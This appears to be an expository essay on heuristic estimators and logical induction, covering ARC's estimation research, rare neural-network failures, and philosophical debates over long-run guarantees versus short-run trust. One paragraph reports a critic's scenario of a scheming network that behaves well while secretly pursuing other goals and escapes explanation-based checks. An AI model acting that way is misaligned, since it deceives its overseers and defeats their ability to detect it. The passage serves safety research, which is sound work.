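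Their example is the sum of 20 digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, which is correct.

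Suppose the estimator has seen only the first proof, and we ask it to estimate what its own estimate will be after the second. The answer should be 90.5. If it expected to move to 92, it should already be at 92. Christiano and colleagues call this *iterated estimation*, and write it as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the set of arguments Π, and Π′ contains some or all of those arguments. A related condition, *error orthogonality*, says that the estimator should expect its error to be uncorrelated with any estimate it could already make. If they were correlated, it could improve its answer by adding a multiple of that other estimate.

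Logical inductors have a similar property called self-trust, but only in the long run, whereas iterated estimation would apply from the first argument onward. But iterated estimation may be too easy to satisfy. A program could recognize questions about its own future estimates and return its current estimate, without reasoning any better about anything else. The condition also refers to the estimator's own code, which makes it hard to use as a guide for writing that code.

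Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a substitute called *accuracy*, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a chosen collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. Linear regression can combine several estimates into an accurate one if we know how they are correlated. But they proved that calculating the correlation between two quick estimates can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, even when the problem is the fairly simple one of finding the average product of several related normal variables.

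They ran into a different difficulty with the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for every such choice. This takes too long for large tables, but the row totals, the column totals and the grand total each give a quick estimate. Combining the three by regression is accurate on average for tables of random normal numbers. But for a 3 × 3 table with one 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is about −0.002, even though a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate avoids negative answers for such tables, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

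Accuracy also depends on the collection of problems, and Christiano and colleagues found no principled way to choose one. They concluded that accuracy wasn't an adequate substitute, and they had no condition that satisfied them. Finding a general estimator that combines arguments sensibly remained an open problem.

### Estimating what neural networks do

The center studies estimators mainly to predict the behavior of neural networks, especially rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, finding a single failure by testing random inputs takes about a billion tests. An argument based on the network's internal structure might give an estimate much sooner.

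In 2025, Wu and Hilton tested several ways to estimate the probability of a neural network's rare outputs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Jacob Hilton reports that methods that use the network's internals beat random sampling. Importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, did better still. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks and to the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that analyzes the structure behind it can do at least as well.

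*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the strongest result so far. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network made of layers of simple units, and a wide one has many units in each layer. The paper presents a method for estimating the average loss of such a network before training, when its weights are still random, without running it on any sample inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

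Logical induction lacks this kind of finite comparison. With ordinary sampling, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many samples. A method that does better is more accurate for the same finite amount of computing, not only in the limit. But untrained networks are probably the easiest case for the presumption of independence, because their weights are independent. Training creates relationships between the weights, and an estimator would have to find the important ones.

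According to *Heuristic explanations*, a page in an online review of alignment research, the programme now aims for estimates of a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. This goal is easier to test than the six properties, but it covers fewer questions. Sampling can estimate how often a network fails, but there is nothing to sample for a single mathematical sentence such as "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", so a method that matched sampling wouldn't necessarily give good probabilities for such sentences.

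Some critics think even the work on neural networks is too ambitious. In a discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a commenter liked the center's ideas but objected to treating them as the foundation for a universal theory of interpreting networks. The commenter wanted more modest work on testing and improving the assumptions researchers already make when analyzing a model. Someone replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director also calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

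A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised a more specific objection, about how to find the arguments. Suppose a network is scheming, meaning it behaves well for now while secretly pursuing other goals. An explanation of its good performance might not mention the scheming, because the scheming doesn't affect performance. The search for arguments would have to include the scheming without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect performance, and the critic saw no way to do that. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that its answers to most of these questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

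## Is a long-run guarantee a reason to trust a belief held now?

Nobody has found a heuristic estimator with all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want. Logical inductors do exist, but most of the theorems about them describe what their prices do eventually. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether a long-run guarantee is a reason to trust a belief held now, and a new version of that question is whether these theorems give a reasoner any reason to trust today's price.

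### Reichenbach's defence of induction

The older question is about *induction*, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no argument can justify induction without already assuming that the future will resemble the past. Hans Reichenbach accepted this in 1938 but thought there was still a practical reason to use induction.

Reichenbach considered someone who observes a series of events and wants to know how often some outcome occurs in the long run. Under the *straight rule*, the estimate is the frequency observed so far. If that frequency approaches a limit, the estimates eventually come within any given margin of it and stay there. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach compared someone using the rule to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but does know that nothing else will.

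Logical induction improves on this in one way, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every sentence has a limit, whereas a series of observations may have no limiting frequency. But neither guarantee includes a time by which the price or frequency will be close to its limit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour both objected that people use induction in the short run and so need a justification that applies there. Salmon added that infinitely many other rules have the same long-run guarantee. We can make one by taking the straight rule's estimates and adding any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero.

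For example, suppose someone estimates how often powers of 3 begin with a 1 by taking the frequency among the first n powers and adding 1,000/n, up to a maximum of 100%. Their estimate is 100% after 1,000 powers, about 40% after 10,000, and about 30.2% after a million. It converges to the right answer, as the straight rule's estimate does, but if they stop after 1,000 powers, their estimate is absurd. The same objection applies to a logical inductor that uses the default rule for its first million days.

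Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler and therefore easier to use, but this doesn't make it more accurate. He also replied that it carries the smallest risk, which isn't true in general. After one observation, the straight rule gives an estimate of 0% or 100%. If the true frequency is 50%, it is off by 50 points whichever outcome was observed, while a rule that estimates 25% or 75% is off by 25. If the true frequency is 100%, the straight rule is exactly right and the other is off by 25. So which rule is safer depends on the true frequency, which is unknown.

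In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon wrote that Reichenbach had failed to persuade most philosophers, but that the justification of induction was still a "genuine and profoundly important problem".

Reichenbach also had to allow that another method, such as consulting a reliable psychic, might work better. He answered that people could use induction to check the psychic's record. Gerhard Schurz later developed this idea into *meta-induction*, which averages the predictions of the available methods and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. It matches the best of them in the long run and can fall behind by only a limited amount in the short run.

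This is a better answer to Salmon because it gives a reason to use the method before the long run arrives. It relies on the same kind of mathematics as Vovk's result about matching the best of K experts and has the same limitations. Schurz's theorems cover finitely many methods, and the record includes only questions with known answers.

Reichenbach compared induction to casting a net in unknown waters, where a fisherman may catch something and is certain to catch nothing if he doesn't try. Marc Lange objected that this assumes the fisherman gives up nothing by trying. A reasoner who uses logical induction can give up a great deal, because LIA could need millions of years to price ten sentences in whole cents, and the reasoner could spend that time looking for proofs instead.

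### Asking for the fewest changes of mind

Formal learning theory is a branch of mathematics and philosophy that studies which methods reliably find the truth. Oliver Schulte, one of its developers, acknowledges in *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999) that a method that converges in the limit can behave in any way in the short run. He and Kevin Kelly therefore added other goals, such as finding the truth quickly and changing one's mind as few times as possible.

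The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives an example from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Suppose we examine emeralds one at a time, and we know that either all of them are green or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. Every emerald so far has been green. The natural method is to predict that all emeralds are green, and to change that prediction only if a blue one turns up. This method always ends with the right answer, after at most one change of mind.

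Now suppose someone who has seen ten green emeralds predicts that emeralds will be blue from number 101 on. If number 101 is green, they have to change their mind. They must eventually predict that all emeralds are green, because otherwise they would never be right if all emeralds were green. If number 500 then turns out to be blue, they have to change their mind again. So someone allowed only one change of mind can't predict a switch at any particular emerald while every emerald seen so far is green, and this applies from the first emerald on.

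The goal of finding the truth quickly rules out refusing to make any prediction for the first million emeralds, which Reichenbach's argument allows.

The argument depends on which possibilities we allow. For some other sets of possibilities, the same standards favor predicting a switch to blue. For others, no reliable method has a limit on how many times it might change its answer. Suppose either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. One reliable method switches answers whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other color. But we could show any reliable method white swans until it answers "white", then black swans until it answers "black", and repeat this as many times as we liked before settling on one color. Reichenbach's frequencies can also move back and forth any number of times before they settle, so a worst-case count of changes doesn't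 single out the straight rule.

For mathematics, the standard of fewest changes of mind favors the wrong method, because it favors a reasoner that never anticipates a proof, and anticipating proofs is the main advantage of logical induction. Suppose the question is whether the deductive process will ever prove φ. A reasoner that answers "no" until a proof arrives (the default rule with c = 0) is right in the long run and changes its mind at most once. A reasoner that answers "yes" before a proof arrives may have to switch to "no" when none comes, then back to "yes" if one comes much later.

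The axioms fix what is provable, so this worst case includes sequences of theorems that can't happen, but the reasoner can't tell which ones they are.

### How often can a price swing?

A milder standard would allow changes of mind but limit the number of large ones. Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, proved such a limit for a Bayesian who updates on a stream of observations. They count the alternating falls and rises of at least α in the Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis. The expected number is at most 1/α, so a Bayesian should expect at most five swings of 20 percentage points or more.

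Long runs of reversals are also unlikely. The probability of 2k or more reversals of size α is at most ((1 − α)/(1 + α))^k, which is about 13% for ten or more reversals of 20 percentage points. Ernest Davis had already proved a stronger bound, the square of this one, which gives 1.7%.

These limits apply from the first observation, but they are averages calculated with the Bayesian's own probabilities. They are also uninformative about mathematics, because a logically omniscient Bayesian never changes its mind about a theorem.

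Leike and Hutter don't discuss logical induction, but we can derive a similar limit for LIA from the limit on each trader's winnings. Suppose the price of φ keeps falling to 40 cents and rising to 60. A trader starts with a dollar, puts all its money into φ as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and sells everything as the price rises from 55 to 60. It buys each share for at most 45 cents and sells it for at least 55, so each full swing multiplies its money by at least 55/45, or about 1.22.

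This trader, like the one that bets on the slow program, needs a budget of 2 dollars. Its winnings must therefore stay below 12 × 2^k dollars if it is kth on LIA's list. As a result, the price of φ can make at most 22 full swings after day k if the trader is third on the list, and at most 357 if it is 100th.

So LIA has a short-run standard of steadiness that holds in every world, not just on average. But the reasoner can't use it to tell whether the last swing is over, or to show that LIA is better than the default rule, whose prices don't swing at all. A price that stays at 50 cents for a million days is steady even if it should have been 99 cents on day 10.

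### Does it help to be closer to an ideal?

A logical inductor's price for a single sentence isn't more trustworthy just because it is close to the limiting price, the obvious ideal. The limiting price of "this digit of π is a 7" is 0 or 1, and for nine digits in ten it is 0. A price of 1 cent is therefore usually closer to the limit than a price of 10 cents. But if a tenth of these sentences are true, the 10-cent price has the lower average Brier penalty, 0.090 compared with 0.098.

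The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have studied a different ideal, coherence, and ask why someone who can't fully obey the laws of probability should try to come closer to obeying them. They measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities and find that some ways of reducing it guarantee better accuracy and smaller losses to a Dutch book.

Suppose that, for some distant digit of π, a share of "the digit is even" costs 20 cents and a share of "the digit is odd" costs 30. Since exactly one of these sentences is true, coherent prices must add up to a dollar. Adding 25 cents to each price gives the nearest coherent prices, 45 and 55 cents. The table shows the total Brier penalty for the two sentences.

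| Prices of "even" and "odd" | Sure loss per pair sold | Penalty if the digit is even | Penalty if it is odd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 30 cents (original) | 50 cents | 0.730 | 0.530 |
| 32.5 and 42.5 cents (halfway) | 25 cents | 0.636 | 0.436 |
| 45 and 55 cents (nearest coherent) | None | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 70 and 30 cents (also coherent) | None | 0.180 | 0.980 |

Moving halfway to the nearest coherent prices reduces the penalty in both cases and halves the sure loss, so someone who can't reach coherence still gains by getting closer. This is because the Brier penalty grows with the distance between the prices and the actual truth values. If we plot prices as points, the coherent ones form a shape whose corners are the possible truth assignments, and moving straight toward the nearest point of this shape brings us closer to every corner.

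But if the reasoner becomes fully coherent by keeping the price of "odd" at 30 cents and raising "even" to 70, its penalty nearly doubles when the digit is odd.

The guarantee also covers only the total for both sentences. If the digit is odd, moving from 20 to 45 cents makes the price of "even" much worse, but the price of "odd" improves enough to make up for it. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement if we score only the original questions. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues got worse Brier scores when they made a language model's answers to questions and their negations more consistent.

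Repairing one relation between prices can also break another. Suppose A costs 80 cents, "not A" costs 70, and "A and B" costs 75. Moving the first two to their nearest coherent prices gives 55 and 45 cents. Now "A and B" costs 20 cents more than A, even though it can't be true unless A is. A trader can sell "A and B" and buy A for a sure profit, which this trade didn't guarantee before the repair.

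A reasoner that stops on day n can use this kind of repair. It can move its prices toward ones that are coherent given D_n, though finding prices that are coherent given all the axioms would require logical omniscience. If the theorems in D_n are true, this move is certain to reduce its total Brier penalty, which is a reason to trust the repaired prices more than the old ones today.

However, finding the nearest coherent prices can require checking exponentially many truth assignments, and a reasoner that uses equal weights has no incoherence to repair. For example, the 11.1% it assigns to each possible first digit of a power of 3 is already coherent. So this argument supports equal weights over a flat default of 1/2, but not logical induction over equal weights.

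### What is the theory for?

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked experts to review three papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it published the reviews as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*. The experts assessed the papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays that led to *Logical Induction*, but not *Logical Induction* itself. Several objected to the papers' focus on the long run.

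One reviewer imagined someone who has to act on the probability of a sentence after a short time. The reviewer suspected that no program could decide whether the current probability was within a given distance of its limit, which would make such schemes "not terribly useful". The reviewer was right that no such program exists, because it could be used to separate provable sentences from refutable ones, as could a bound on the waiting time.

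Another reviewer pointed out that an inductively coherent system could be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing. That reviewer preferred to study whether real systems behave reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, a method for training programs by reward that tends to overestimate how good its options are. Researchers had found this bias and corrected it with double Q-learning, which also improved performance. A reviewer of the paper on delays thought it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power to answer a question about limited computing power.

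Nate Soares, then the institute's director, accepted much of this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), agreeing that neither paper was very compelling on its own. He found it interesting that the simple methods for respecting logical relations seemed incompatible with those for learning statistical patterns, and attempts to combine the two had produced logical induction.

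He also said that the institute was starting from ideals such as Solomonoff induction and "working inwards", not looking for practical algorithms. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so an algorithm with a doubly exponential running time was progress from his point of view.

Soares argued that practical systems would use heuristics, but that heuristics that approximate something that doesn't work probably won't work well either. This is a good reason to reject a flawed ideal, such as one that becomes inconsistent when it reasons about itself, but it doesn't show that approximating a sound ideal will work. An ideal reasoner might need 10^100 days to become sensible, in which case a perfect copy of its first million days would be useless.

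Kosoy defended the theory against Rob's criticism. She saw the 2016 algorithm as an existence proof that certain long-run aims can be achieved together. This is probably the easiest claim to defend, but an existence proof is no reason to trust a particular price today. Kosoy later said that the theory had helped move her toward models that describe only part of the world, and that she didn't think logic was the important part.

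Abram Demski has said that logical induction greatly improved his understanding of how mathematicians make conjectures, because it gives some idea of what it would mean to do this well. He accepts that people must do it some other way, since the algorithm is infeasible. Similarly, a participant in the thread about Rob's criticism used logical induction in research they hoped would matter for practical algorithms, but doubted that any such algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, partly because fixed points are so hard to find.

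In the comments on the forum post *We are the Athenians, not the Spartans*, endoself, who had studied logical induction, was more optimistic. They expected practical systems to be "close enough" to meeting the criterion that many conclusions about logical inductors would apply to those systems. The person they were talking to was unconvinced, and said that ignoring the resources that computing takes was like designing a vehicle while ignoring drag.

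Any computable prices up to day N are the beginning of some logical inductor, so by the criterion alone, every system that has run for finitely many days is equally close. To make the claim of "close enough" testable, endoself would need a measure that the criterion leaves out, such as how much money a particular set of traders has made so far. A practical system might do well on such a measure, but the evidence would then come from its record rather than from the theorems about the long run.

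### Comparisons with other theories

Defenders of logical induction often point out that other respected theories also offer long-run guarantees. Kosoy's main example was statistical learning theory, which studies how well a program that fits its training examples will do on new ones. A central theorem is that choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training examples works in the long run, provided the set of rules isn't too flexible.

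But this theory also gives figures for finite samples. Suppose a program chooses among a million rules using 10,000 independent examples. With probability at least 99%, every rule's error rate on the examples is within

√((ln 1,000,000 + ln 200) / 20,000) ≈ 0.031

of its true error rate. Someone who stops after 10,000 examples therefore knows that the chosen rule's measured error rate is probably off by no more than about 3 percentage points. There is no similar calculation for the price of an arbitrary sentence, so the comparison breaks down on exactly the point that Rob and Alex were worried about.

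Structural risk minimization is a closer match because it also works through an infinite list of possibilities. Someone who has chosen a rule can still calculate a bound on its error from the rule's place on the list and the number of examples. A reasoner that uses LIA can calculate a similar bound on a trader's winnings, but not on the error of a single price.

Kosoy also used statistical learning theory to argue that an impractical method can have practical counterparts. Finding the neural network that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples is computationally hard in general, but engineers use *gradient descent*, which improves a network in small steps, and it works well even though nobody fully understands why. She expected logical induction to have efficient counterparts for some large class of problems. That may be right, but engineers could check gradient descent by testing networks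 on new examples, and a reasoner can't run that test on a sentence whose proof is out of reach.

The comparison with Solomonoff induction is stronger. Ray Solomonoff proved that if a program L bits long generates the probabilities for a sequence of bits, the total expected squared error of his method's predictions is at most L × ln(2)/2. For a program of 1,000 bits, this is about 347, however long the sequence is. The bound applies from the first bit, much like LIA's limit on the winnings of a trader with a short program. LIA also has the advantage of being computable.

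The endoself thread also has a blunt reply to this comparison, that nobody needed Solomonoff induction to build neural networks. The two bounds also differ in what they guarantee to someone who stops. In Solomonoff's setting, the next bit always arrives, so a method with a total squared error of at most 347 has an average squared error of at most 0.00035 after a million predictions. A reasoner that has priced a million mathematical sentences may have seen the answers to only a few of them, and a bound on its losses from settled bets doesn't limit the errors in its other prices.
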